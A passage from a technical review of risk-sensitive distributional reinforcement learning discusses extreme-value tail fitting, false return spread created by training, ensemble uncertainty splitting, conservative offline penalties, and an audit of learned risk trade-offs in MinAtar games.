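3. It nudges one parameter of the policy, reruns the batch with the same random seed and fits a new tail above the same threshold. The change in CVaR, divided by the size of the nudge, is the estimated slope.
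4. It does this for every parameter, adjusts the policy and starts again with a new threshold.

If no candidate gives an acceptable fit, the agent uses the sample average instead. It also rejects candidates with a shape parameter $\xi$ above 0.9, because the factor $1/(1-\xi)$ would make the CVaR estimate very large.

Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on losses drawn from an exact generalised Pareto distribution whose scale depended on a single policy parameter. At an $\alpha$ of 0.2%, the plain method uses only the 4 tail losses in each batch of 2,000. The policy parameter approached its best value faster with POTPG at all three shape parameters they tried (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and the advantage grew as the shape parameter increased. The CVaR estimate was clearly better only at 0.8. This was an easy test for POTPG because its central assumption was true by construction.

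The second test was a hedging problem. A bank has sold an option and must decide what share of the option's gamma, a type of risk, to offset by buying other options, which are expensive. Davar and colleagues simulated a million outcomes for each of several shares and found that offsetting about 60% gave the best CVaR at 0.1%. Over 100 training runs, POTPG came much closer to that share than the plain method did, especially with batches of 1,000 episodes, where the plain estimate is based on only one or two losses. Neither method converged to the best share, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias of both estimators in finite samples. Still, POTPG improved the decision as well as the estimate, in a test where the true tail was not designed to suit the fit.

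POTPG needs one extra batch of episodes for every parameter of the policy, which rules out neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this obstacle by estimating the scale and shape from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\Big), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y(1-\hat\xi)$$

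These are smooth functions of the simulated losses, so software can compute the slope for all of the hedging network's nearly 10,000 parameters in one pass. At each update, the agent chooses a threshold using tests like those in POTPG, then treats it as a constant while computing the slope.

The formula always gives $\hat\xi$ below 0.5, because a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.5 or more has no finite variance to match. Suppose the true shape in the worked case is 0.75, so that the mean excess is 16 and the CVaR is 406. An agent that knows the mean excess exactly but cannot use a shape above 0.5 computes a CVaR of at most 220. Davar and colleagues also used this formula in their hedging test, because it was more stable there than maximum likelihood. It is more stable partly because it excludes the heaviest tails.

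Where the best policy was known, Pérez Mendoza and Godin's agents took similar paths to it under the fitted and plain objectives. Their main test was again hedging, this time with a share price that occasionally jumps. Over four training runs at an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, the fitted objective reduced the CVaR faster than the plain one during roughly the first 15 passes through the data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two objectives performed equally well.

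Pérez Mendoza and Godin then compared trained policies on ordinary episodes and on 3,000 episodes selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Plain CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes, mean | -1.31 | -1.31 |
| Ordinary episodes, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme payoffs, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme payoffs, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

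The difference on extreme payoffs is large, but both agents were trained to reduce the largest hedging losses, which may occur in other episodes. If the two policies really have similar CVaRs, the one trained with the fitted tail presumably loses more in other bad episodes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equally large reduction in overall risk.

Scarce data probably do not explain the difference either. It persisted when the training set grew from 50,000 episodes to 400,000, which gave the plain method 400 episodes in the worst 0.1% instead of 50. The fitted objective depends on the mean and variance of all the excesses, so it may simply reward a different kind of policy. The agents also did not have to extrapolate to an unfamiliar event, because at the stated rate of jumps about one training episode in forty contains a jump.

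### Fitting the tail to a critic's predictions

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models the tail of a distributional critic with a generalised Pareto distribution. Its agent, EVAC, has an ordinary quantile critic and two further networks that output the tail's scale and shape for each state and action. The threshold is always the critic's 96% quantile of losses, so it moves with the critic as the policy changes. EVAC does not test whether the generalised Pareto distribution fits the losses above that threshold.

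To build a training target, the agent draws 96% of the time from the critic's quantiles below the threshold. The other 4% of the time, it draws an excess from the fitted tail and adds it to the threshold. It then discounts the result and adds the reward as usual. To fit the tail, it draws quantiles above the 96% level from the critic, subtracts the threshold and adjusts the tail's scale and shape by maximum likelihood.

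The excesses in this fit are predictions rather than observed losses, so drawing more of them gives the agent no new information about the environment. If the critic's predictions leave out a disaster, the tail is extrapolated from a distribution that omits it, and the critic then trains on targets that include this extrapolation. Fitting a smooth curve can still make erratic quantile estimates more stable, which may be enough to improve training.

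Somavaji NS and colleagues offer a proof that the fitted tail reduces the variance of high quantile estimates. For the 99% quantile with a threshold at 96%, their formulas give a variance that is 3% of the usual value. But they compare $N$ excesses with $N$ ordinary losses, which contain only $0.04N$ excesses. When both estimates use the same data, the variance is 76% of the usual value, and even that assumes the agent knows the threshold quantile exactly.

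Experiments on simulated robots compared EVAC with three risk-averse methods that use quantile critics without a fitted tail, training five agents per method. At each step that a robot spent over a speed or tilt limit, or inside a hazard, it had a small chance of a penalty. The table shows the average share of steps spent over the limit or in a hazard.

| Task | Chance of penalty | EVAC | Other agents |
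|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 17% to 41% |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11% to 56% |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 15% to 20% |
| One large hazard | 5% | 0% | 11% to 18% |
| Several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13% to 22% |

This is a consistent improvement in behaviour, though on Walker2d EVAC collected less than a third of the reward of the best-scoring agent. But the penalties are less rare than they seem. A robot that runs too fast for 60 steps has a 95% chance of at least one penalty, so an agent that keeps breaking the limit is penalised many times per episode. The experiment shows that EVAC handles noisy penalties better, but it hardly tests extrapolation beyond the data.

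The reported CVaRs are harder to interpret, because Somavaji NS and colleagues define them using the critic's quantiles. When they lowered the threshold on HalfCheetah from the 96% to the 90% quantile, the robot exceeded the speed limit in 35% of steps instead of 3%, yet the CVaR of its returns rose from 157 to 184. If that figure comes from the critic, the rise shows only that the less careful agent's critic was more optimistic. When penalties varied in size on the same robot, EVAC again broke the limit least often of the four agents but had the lowest CVaR.

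One experiment compared the return distributions learned by EVAC and other agents with returns from actual runs, starting from one fixed state. On HalfCheetah the average gap between quantiles was 14.9 for EVAC and 38 to 58 for the other agents, and on Hopper it was 0.6 for EVAC and 29 to 87 for the others. However, each critic predicted the returns of its own agent's policy, and a policy that avoids penalties produces returns that are easier to predict. The gap is also averaged over the whole distribution. A comparison on one shared policy, restricted to the worst few per cent of returns, would show whether the fitted tail is more accurate.

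### A fitted tail as a safety margin

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), applies extreme value theory to agents that maximise reward under a limit on total cost. Their algorithm, EVO, keeps the mean cost plus a margin within the limit. The margin is a quantile of the distribution fitted to the excesses. For example, if the limit is 25, a policy with a mean cost of 15 is acceptable if its margin is at most 10.

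The threshold is the mean cost, which adjusts as the policy changes and requires no search. But it is far lower than the theorem requires, since in many distributions a third to a half of all outcomes exceed the mean. Gao and colleagues report that the generalised Pareto distribution fit their training data better than a normal distribution did. They acknowledge that the fit may be unsatisfactory when extreme costs are only slightly larger than ordinary ones, and suggest applying a nonlinear transformation before fitting to enlarge the differences.

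To get more excesses, EVO also uses costs recorded under older policies. It multiplies each cost by the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. This correction can preserve the mean, but not the tail. If the old policy took an action costing 100 in 10% of cases and the new one takes it in 5%, the corrected data contain a cost of 50 in 10% of cases instead of 100 in 5%. Taking several samples from one episode is also a problem because they aren't independent, since the costs that follow neighbouring steps are mostly the same.

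EVO adjusts the level of the margin's quantile during training. It raises the level when the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it when the mean cost is below. If the level reaches zero, the margin disappears and only the ordinary limit on the mean remains. The designer does not specify how rare an event the agent should guard against. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also concerns the expected cost, which an update cannot push over the limit if the margin is large enough.

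In eight simulated tasks with six training runs each, EVO quickly brought costs below the limit and kept them there. Its returns were close to those of constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that limits only the mean cost. EVO had the highest ratio of average return to violation rate in seven of the tasks, though some of the margins were narrow. None of the rival methods estimates the tail directly from samples. The closest comparison is with a version of EVO that uses a constant quantile constraint instead of the fitted one. That version also kept costs below the limit but earned less reward.

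EVO worked with only 10 samples in one task and slightly more than 20 in another. Even if all 20 samples were excesses, the standard error of a shape parameter near 0.25 would be 0.28, so the samples give almost no information about how heavy the tail is. A more likely explanation for the good results is that any margin that grows when costs rise and shrinks when they fall keeps the agent below the limit. EVO also replays extreme samples more often during training, and its returns fell when Gao and colleagues removed that feature.

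### Bounded losses and unfamiliar disasters

Many environments have a worst possible return. If every reward lies between -1 and 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no loss can exceed 100, so the CVaR of 115 in the worked case is impossible. The true shape near such a bound is zero or negative, but the CVaR formulas of Troop and colleagues and of Davar and colleagues are for shapes of zero or more. Pérez Mendoza and Godin raise any negative estimate to zero. If the true shape in the worked case were -0.25, this would raise the CVaR from 21 to 26, making the agent slightly too cautious. A heavy-tailed fit can be accurate for losses far below the bound and fail only near it, so a designer who knows the worst possible loss can cap the fitted tail there.

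Disasters of a fixed size cause a different problem. The risky action in the first section loses 80 in 4% of cases and gains 20 otherwise. Every loss above a threshold of 0 exceeds it by exactly 80, so the excesses have zero variance, and the formula for the shape divides by that variance. The theorem does not cover this action at any threshold, because its largest loss has a positive probability. A crash that ends an episode with a standard penalty causes much the same problem.

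The most serious limitation concerns disasters unlike any loss already seen. Suppose the worked case, with a shape of 0.25, describes a robot's ordinary accidents, and that once in 10,000 tries a battery fire causes a loss of 1,000. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 tries include no fire. In that case, an agent that fits the ordinary accidents perfectly will estimate the CVaR at 0.1% as 51, while the true figure is about 147. No goodness-of-fit test can reveal the error, because the fitted tail matches all the data. Lowering the threshold only adds more ordinary accidents. The agent will not learn about battery fires until one happens or a designer who knows about batteries tells it about the risk.

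## Spread that comes from training rather than the environment

A critic can also err in the opposite direction and predict variation that the environment does not have. Prasad found clear cases in a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. Once the player has missed the ball beyond recovery, 2,000 simulated continuations all give exactly the same return. The critic nevertheless predicted wide distributions for the two best-ranked actions, with curves that crossed, as though one action were safer than the other. (Higher returns are better again from here on.)

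### How training creates a spread

A critic starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them gradually. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, illustrate this with a quantile critic that starts from a uniform distribution and learns a return that never varies. Until the critic converges, all the spread it predicts is estimation error. If the return does vary, the spread combines estimation error with real randomness, and the prediction alone does not show how much comes from each.

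The pinball loss can even create spread among estimates that start out equal. Suppose a critic has five points, at levels from 10% to 90%, and trains with a step size of 1 on the safe action from the first section, which always returns 15. All five points start at 0. Each update raises a point below 15 by its level, so the 90% point rises by 0.9 and the 10% point by 0.1. After 50 updates, four points have reached 15 but the 10% point is only at 5, which leaves a false lower tail. If all five start at 30 instead, 50 updates bring the lower four down to 15 but the 90% point only to 25, which leaves a false upper tail.

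In a learning agent, the target also moves. If the improving policy raises the return by 0.2 per update, the lowest point, which rises by only 0.1, falls further behind for as long as the improvement lasts. (These rates apply to separately stored points and plain gradient steps. Neural networks with shared weights and adaptive step sizes behave less regularly.)

A changing policy can also mix returns from different policies into one estimated distribution. Suppose the next state offers one action that always returns 10 and another that always returns 20, and the agent keeps switching between them while its estimates settle. Half of the training targets for the earlier state are then 10 and half are 20, so a slowly learning critic gives each return equal probability, although neither action's return is random. Prasad found false spread in C51, QR-DQN and IQN, which represent distributions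 differently. He infers by elimination that it comes from the bootstrapped targets they share, which a neural network learns while the policy changes.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset must also guess the value of actions that the data do not contain. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from factory scheduling. The data include an operation run on two machines, with rewards of -3 and -5, but never on a third. Because the critic was trained only on bad results from the first two, it may rate the third machine highest, even if that machine is the worst. An agent with access to the environment would try the third machine and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. It also uses the same estimate in its training targets whenever its policy picks that machine.

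### What a false tail does to a choice

The effect of a false tail depends on which end of the return distribution it is on and on the agent's risk measure. Suppose a critic that represents each distribution with ten points has learned the safe action's distribution correctly except for one point, which is off by 50.

| Rule | Correct value | Lowest point at -35 | Highest point at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
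| Mean | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR at 10% | 15 | -35 | 15 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | 15 | -12.5 | 17.5 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 15 | 7.75 | 17.75 |

With the false lower tail, an agent using any of these rules gives up the certain 15 for a certain 12. With the false upper tail, a pure CVaR agent is unaffected, but an agent using any of the other rules prefers the 15 to a certain 17. The variance penalty does not prevent this, because in this example the error adds more to the mean than to the penalty. A lower tail that is too thin has the opposite effect to a false one, leading the agent to accept a dangerous action, as in the examples of omitted disasters.

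Overestimates do more damage than their frequency suggests, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to select them. If ten actions are equally good and their estimated means have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. Bootstrapping passes this excess back to earlier states. If every state offers such a choice and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bias $b$ satisfies $b = 0.9\,(b + 1.54)$ and settles near 14. A CVaR agent likewise tends to select actions whose estimated lower tails are too thin, as in the earlier example of ten risky actions tried 50 times each.

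If the critic predicts costs, CVaR averages the upper tail. A false upper tail then makes a safe action look dangerous, and an upper tail that is too thin hides danger. An agent seeking low costs tends to select actions whose costs it has underestimated. A repair that lowers the highest reward quantiles would therefore be harmful if applied unchanged to costs, so COX-Q drops the lowest cost quantiles instead.

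### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

If several networks train on the same experience from different random starting points, they should agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) uses this disagreement to split the total variance of a predicted return into two parts. Model uncertainty is the variance of each quantile across the networks that are plausible given the data, averaged over all quantile levels. Environment randomness is the variance across quantile levels after averaging the networks' quantile curves.

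In principle this requires many networks, but Clements and colleagues prove that two are enough for estimates that are correct on average. If $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the $i$-th quantiles of two networks drawn independently from the plausible ones, the estimates are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \text{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big)$$

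The table compares an action that neither network has learned about with a coin flip between 5 and 25 that both have learned well.

| Action | Network A | Network B | Model part | Environment part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 5, 25, 5, 25 | 5, 5, 25, 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Familiar coin flip | 5, 5, 25, 25 | 5, 5, 25, 25 | 0 | 100 |

Each network alone gives a variance of 100 in both rows, so a designer with only one network would mistake the unfamiliar action for a coin flip.

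Clements and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour in a small grid world with a cliff. The route along the edge returns 4.8 on average, but at each step on the ledge there is a 5% chance that wind blows the agent off. The safe route always returns 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half the estimated standard deviation from each action's mean. One used the variance of a single network's quantiles, and the other used only the part of the variance attributed to the environment. Over 30 training runs, both learned to take the safe route, but the first took longer to find it and fell more often, because it overestimated the randomness and so also penalised the safe route while that route was still unfamiliar.

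The method assumes that the two networks' errors are unrelated. That assumption fails if the designer forces the quantiles into order, the repair described in the section on stored distributions. Sorting network A's outputs for the unfamiliar action gives 5, 5, 25, 25, and the estimates become identical to those for the coin flip. If both curves rise from the lowest level to the highest, their covariance is always positive, so the method attributes some of the spread to the environment even before training.

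The assumption also fails when the targets themselves are wrong. In the agent of Clements and colleagues, both networks train on the same bootstrapped targets. If policy changes have spread those targets out, both networks learn the same false spread, and their covariance includes it in the estimate of environment randomness. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that, with bootstrapping, their estimate of model uncertainty covers the one-step target rather than the total return. The method can identify unfamiliar actions, but it does not detect an error that all the networks share. In Prasad's audit, averaging an ensemble's quantiles removed only some of the false risk.

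Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to ensembles that switches off random parts of one network and compares the outputs. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts both, along with two other methods from supervised learning, to reinforcement learning agents. The paper reports that agents carefully equipped with such methods can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, both during training and when tested in unfamiliar environments.

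Mavrin and colleagues use a single network and a schedule instead. Their agent explores by adding a bonus to each action's mean, and the bonus is the predicted spread multiplied by

$$c_t = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far. They tested the idea on ten gambles, where the best had a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. With a constant multiplier, the agent kept choosing the noisier gambles, because their spread never disappeared. With the shrinking multiplier it performed much better. A deep version of the agent, which uses only the spread above the median, outperformed QR-DQN in 12 of 14 hard Atari games. The schedule assumes that estimation error shrinks at the same rate for every action, including those the agent rarely tries. It also suppresses real randomness along with the error. This suits an agent that explores and then maximises the mean, but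 a cautious agent needs to keep the real part.

### Dropping the highest quantiles

Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), the method introduced in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), corrects overestimates without identifying their source. It pools the points of several critics, sorts them and leaves the highest ones out of the training target. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the rule. With $K$ critics of $M$ points each and $d$ dropped points, the targets are

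$$y_i = r + \gamma\, z_{(i)}(s',a'), \qquad i = 1,\dots,KM-d$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest point in the pool. (The full rule also includes a bonus for varied actions.)

Suppose an action always returns 15, and two critics predict 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 14, 15, 16, 18, 27. The pooled mean is 16.5. TQC drops the highest points from the pool, and dropping 18 and 27 lowers the mean to 15. Taking the lower of the two critics' means, a common alternative, would also give 15 here, but TQC lets the designer adjust the correction one point at a time. The TQC paper reports that combining several critics improved scores further.

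The rule assumes that the highest points are errors. If an action really returns 60 in a fifth of cases and 10 otherwise, perfect critics place two of their ten pooled points at 60. Dropping these two points lowers the mean from 20 to 10, so the agent prefers an action that always returns 12. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* notes that TQC is sensitive to the number of dropped points and that the best number differs between environments.

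Truncation also distorts the lower tail, because dropping the top points gives each remaining point a larger share of the probability. Suppose TQC drops the top 8% at every update and the agent is ten steps away from the risky action, with no discounting and no other rewards. Each step back multiplies the stored probability of disaster by $1/0.92$, so after ten steps it grows from 4% to 9.2%. The critic's CVaR at 10% is then -72 instead of -20. This may do little harm to an agent that uses the mean, but a cautious agent would greatly overestimate the danger.

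### Penalties for actions missing from the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers an offline agent's estimates for actions missing from the dataset. Its penalty pushes down the highest estimated mean returns in each state and pushes up the mean for the recorded action. Ordinary training on rewards counteracts the penalty for actions in the data, but missing actions have no recorded outcomes to counteract it, so their estimates stay low.

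*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea to the whole distribution. Its algorithm, CODAC, draws a random quantile level $u$ at each update. If $q_u(s,a)$ is the predicted return at that level, the average penalty for a recorded state and action is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{\,q_u(s,a')} - q_u(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, so the penalty mostly lowers the estimate for whichever action looks best at that level. ORAAC, another risk-averse offline method from 2021, instead keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

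CODAC's penalty can push down a false upper tail much harder than the CQL penalty does. Suppose the recorded action always returns 5, and the critic predicts nine points at 0 and one at 20 for an action missing from the data. The missing action's mean is only 2, so the CQL penalty directs about 5% of its downward push at that action and divides that share equally among the ten points. At the top quantile level, CODAC directs almost its entire push at the missing action, so it pushes the false point down about 21 times as hard.

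Van Remmerden and colleagues checked whether a penalty on the mean leaves the upper tail uncontrolled in practice. Their agent assigns factory operations to machines so that all jobs finish as early as possible. Processing times are fixed, so the only real spread in returns comes from the policy's own later choices. The critic has 64 quantile points and a CQL penalty. They replayed recorded schedules and compared the critic's predictions for the available actions in each state, making more than 1.3 million comparisons. In 7.2% of them, the action with the lower mean had the higher 95% quantile. In 89.7% of states, the same action ranked first by both measures. Van Remmerden and colleagues conclude that a low mean with a very optimistic upper tail is uncommon.

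However, the check compares the critic's estimates only with one another, not with the results of actual schedules. If a false upper tail raises both the mean and the 95% quantile of the same action, the two rankings still agree. The 7.2% is therefore not an error rate, because some disagreements may be correct and some agreements may be shared errors. The check also leaves out the lower tail, which a CVaR agent would use.

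In the same study, replacing the CQL penalty with CODAC's did not help. The average gap between the agent's schedules and the best known ones was 1.6% larger than with CQL at the best setting of CODAC's penalty, and 23.6% larger at the strongest. But removing the CQL penalty increased the gap by only 1.9%. The agent had learned from random schedules, which covered so many actions that it had little need for any penalty. It also maximised the mean, and van Remmerden and colleagues say that an agent with a risk-sensitive objective may benefit from penalising the full distribution.

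### When pessimism passes for measured risk

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it treats a learned return distribution as a measure of its own ignorance. The paper warns that the reverse mistake, treating ignorance as spread in the returns, can be equally damaging, particularly for a risk-sensitive agent. Suppose an agent has taken a risky action thousands of times and correctly estimates its 10% CVaR as -20. It has never tried a second action, which always returns 15, but a conservative penalty has lowered that action's estimated CVaR to -20 as well. The agent ranks the two actions equally, although only the first estimate describes real outcomes. Trying the second action a few dozen times would show that its estimate is wrong, while more tries of the first would confirm the -20. Strengthening the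 penalty would lower the second estimate further without any change in the environment.

CODAC's penalty can create a false lower tail even when the critic has no false upper tail to correct. If the recorded action is risky and the critic predicts a return of 15 at every quantile for an action missing from the data, the missing action looks better at the lowest quantiles, where the risky action returns -80. The penalty therefore lowers those quantiles of the missing action most, giving it a bad lower tail that no recorded outcome produced.

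Such pessimism can still lead to good decisions. An agent that cannot safely test an action has reason to avoid it, and RACER pools its critics' predictions for this purpose. But the resulting CVaR includes a safety margin whose size depends on the penalty or on how the critics differ, so the designer can no longer read $\alpha$ as the fraction of actual outcomes that the agent guards against. The method of Clements and colleagues can keep this margin separate from the estimated environment risk, which would let the designer adjust each independently.

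More varied data reduce the need for a margin. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained their agent on random schedules and, separately, on schedules from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters good solutions. The best random schedules took 28% longer than the best known ones, while the best from the genetic algorithm took 7% longer. Yet the agent produced better schedules after training on the random data, with an average gap of 10.7% instead of 13.1%. The random data contained far more distinct combinations of state and action, and the researchers suggest that records of poor choices help a conservative critic distinguish bad actions from unobserved ones. But when they cut the recorded schedules short at random, the agent trained on random data did worst of all.

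## Checking learned risk against real outcomes

A designer can check a predicted spread of returns by having the agent take the same action many times from the same situation and recording the actual returns. Early checks used small grid worlds, as in the test by Dabney and colleagues described earlier. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) compared the distributions learned by C51, QR-DQN, IQN and other agents with recorded returns in another random grid world. The agents could find an optimal policy there, but the paper calls the errors in their return distributions concerning and reports that a poor policy does not explain them.

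Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested the predictions that matter most to a cautious agent, namely those in which two actions differ in risk. (The audit has also circulated as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, the title used in earlier sections.)

### The excess Wasserstein gap

Draw the cumulative probability curves of two actions' returns on one graph. Wherever the first action's curve is higher, that action is more likely to return so little. Let $A$ be the total area where the first curve is higher and $B$ the total area where the second is higher. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions is $A + B$, and the difference between their means is $|A - B|$. Prasad's measure, the excess Wasserstein gap, subtracts one from the other:

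$$\Delta = W_1 - |\mu_1 - \mu_2| = (A + B) - |A - B| = 2\min(A, B)$$

The gap is zero only if one of the areas is zero, in which case the curves never cross and one action is at least as good at every quantile. A positive gap means the curves cross. As the first section explained, caution can change the choice only when they do.

For the safe and risky actions from the first section, the risky curve is higher between -80 and 15, which gives an area of $95 \times 0.04 = 3.8$. The safe curve is higher between 15 and 20, which gives an area of $5 \times 0.96 = 4.8$. The distance is the sum of these areas, 8.6. The means differ by 1, so the gap is $8.6 - 1 = 7.6$.

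The measure is not specific to the lower tail. The action that usually returned 12 and rarely returned 112 has a gap of 5.76 from the safe action, although its rare outcome is a gain. The measure also does not detect errors that affect both actions equally. If a critic's estimates omit a disaster that is equally likely after either action, the gap stays the same.

### Two thousand restarts per action

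Prasad trained agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. The games include random events, and they repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose one time in ten. The audit of each trained agent had four steps.

1. The agent played until it had visited 2,000 different states. Prasad ranked them by the predicted gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means.
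2. He picked 49 states from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
3. For each of the two actions, he restarted the game 2,000 times from saved copies of the state, forced the action and let the agent follow its policy to the end of the game or for 1,000 steps.
4. He computed the gap between the recorded returns and compared it with the prediction.

A predicted trade-off counts as refuted if it is larger than 97.5% of the gaps obtained by resampling the recorded returns. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the measured gap is clearly larger than the gap between two random halves of a single action's returns, which can differ only by noise. With so many tests, some would come out positive by chance, so Prasad applied a correction meant to keep false positives to about a tenth of all positive results. Confirmation shows only that the game has a real trade-off in that state,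 and the predicted size may still be wrong.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong answers, in opposite directions. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same random events and all predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the mistake because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. Giving each copy a new random seed fixed it.

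The second version of the audit used 200 restarts and a small fixed threshold. It confirmed about two thirds of the predicted trade-offs, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. The gap can never be negative, so two samples from the same distribution almost always show a positive gap. At a Breakout state with highly variable returns, this false gap averaged about 0.07 with 200 restarts and exceeded 0.22 in one out of twenty comparisons. It shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ restarts, so the final audit compares each state's gap with that state's own noise level.

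### Trade-offs that the games do not contain

The main audit covered 33 training runs, five per game for QR-DQN and three per game each for C51 and IQN. The last column gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gaps.

| Critic | Game | Refuted, top 2% of states | Refuted, other states | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | -0.01 |
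| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | -0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | -0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | -0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | -0.08 |

After correction, Prasad did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. Predictions outside the top 2% were refuted less often, but they were not necessarily better, because small predictions are hard to distinguish from noise. In a fifth of the top Breakout states for QR-DQN, the player had already missed the ball, as in the states described in the previous section.

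One possible explanation is that the same screen can hide different game situations, which would make outcomes look random to the agent. Prasad therefore saved copies from up to 16 visits to each state and measured how much the average return differed between them. In states where it differed little, the refutation rate for the top predictions was 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. (Only one such state was available in Seaquest.)

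Prasad also shuffled QR-DQN's predicted gaps among the audited states and repeated the tests 1,000 times. On average, the tests refuted 81% of the largest shuffled predictions and 79% of the real ones. The critics were therefore no better than chance at identifying which states had large trade-offs.

This comparison and the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If the games contain no detectable trade-offs, no critic could place its predictions better than a shuffled one, and no predictions could correlate with the measured gaps, which would be mostly noise. Prasad concedes that the lack of confirmations is partly due to the games and bases his argument on the refutations. The refutations do show that the critics regularly predict substantial trade-offs where none exist.

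For the same reason, the audit provides little evidence about the opposite error, in which a critic overlooks a real danger. The audited states had no real trade-offs large enough to detect, and the detection threshold was typically about 0.07. Even with 2,000 restarts, there is a 37% chance of missing a disaster that happens on average once in 2,000 tries.

More training did not remove the false trade-offs. In Breakout, the refutation rate for QR-DQN's top predictions was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million. Over the same period, the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 and the average size of those predictions grew from 0.135 to 0.181. Across all 33 runs, agents with higher scores had about the same refutation rates as the others.

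The best evidence that training creates these trade-offs comes from agents that learned the same game from different random seeds. When Prasad took a state where one QR-DQN agent predicted a large gap and showed it to the others, they typically predicted a gap only 3.8% as large. If the risk came from the game itself, the other agents should have learned it too.

### A corridor where the risk is real

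To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents in the corridor described in the first section, where each step offers a sure reward or a fair coin flip with the same mean. The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states. The other four had no gamble. It refuted none of the 42 top predictions, and the correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92.

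A second version used much smaller gambles, comparable in size to the false trade-offs in MinAtar.

| Size of gamble | States | Confirmed | Mean measured gap | Mean predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.40 | 93 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit can therefore detect trade-offs as small as 0.05, and this type of critic can learn which actions are riskier. But the critic predicted less than half of the real gap at every size of gamble. This underestimate did no harm in the corridor, because the two actions have equal means and a cautious agent only needs to know which one varies more.

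Underestimating the spread could do harm if the gamble had a higher average return. Suppose the largest gamble in the table returned 0.75 plus or minus 0.4, and the critic shrank that spread in the same proportion, to about 0.19. An agent using CVaR at 10% would value the gamble at 0.56 and prefer it to a sure 0.5, although its true CVaR is 0.35. Risk is also easy to learn in the corridor, because the bad outcome of each gamble happens half the time.

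### Choosing by the predicted tail

Prasad used the same restarts to test decisions. Within the top 2% of states, he looked at those where one action clearly had the higher actual CVaR at 10%. He then counted how often the agent would have picked that action if it chose by predicted CVaR, and how often if it chose by predicted mean.

| Critic | Game | Safer action picked by CVaR | Safer action picked by mean |
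|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | Breakout | 79% | 42% |
| IQN | Seaquest | 51% | 49% |
| IQN | Asterix | 47% | 73% |

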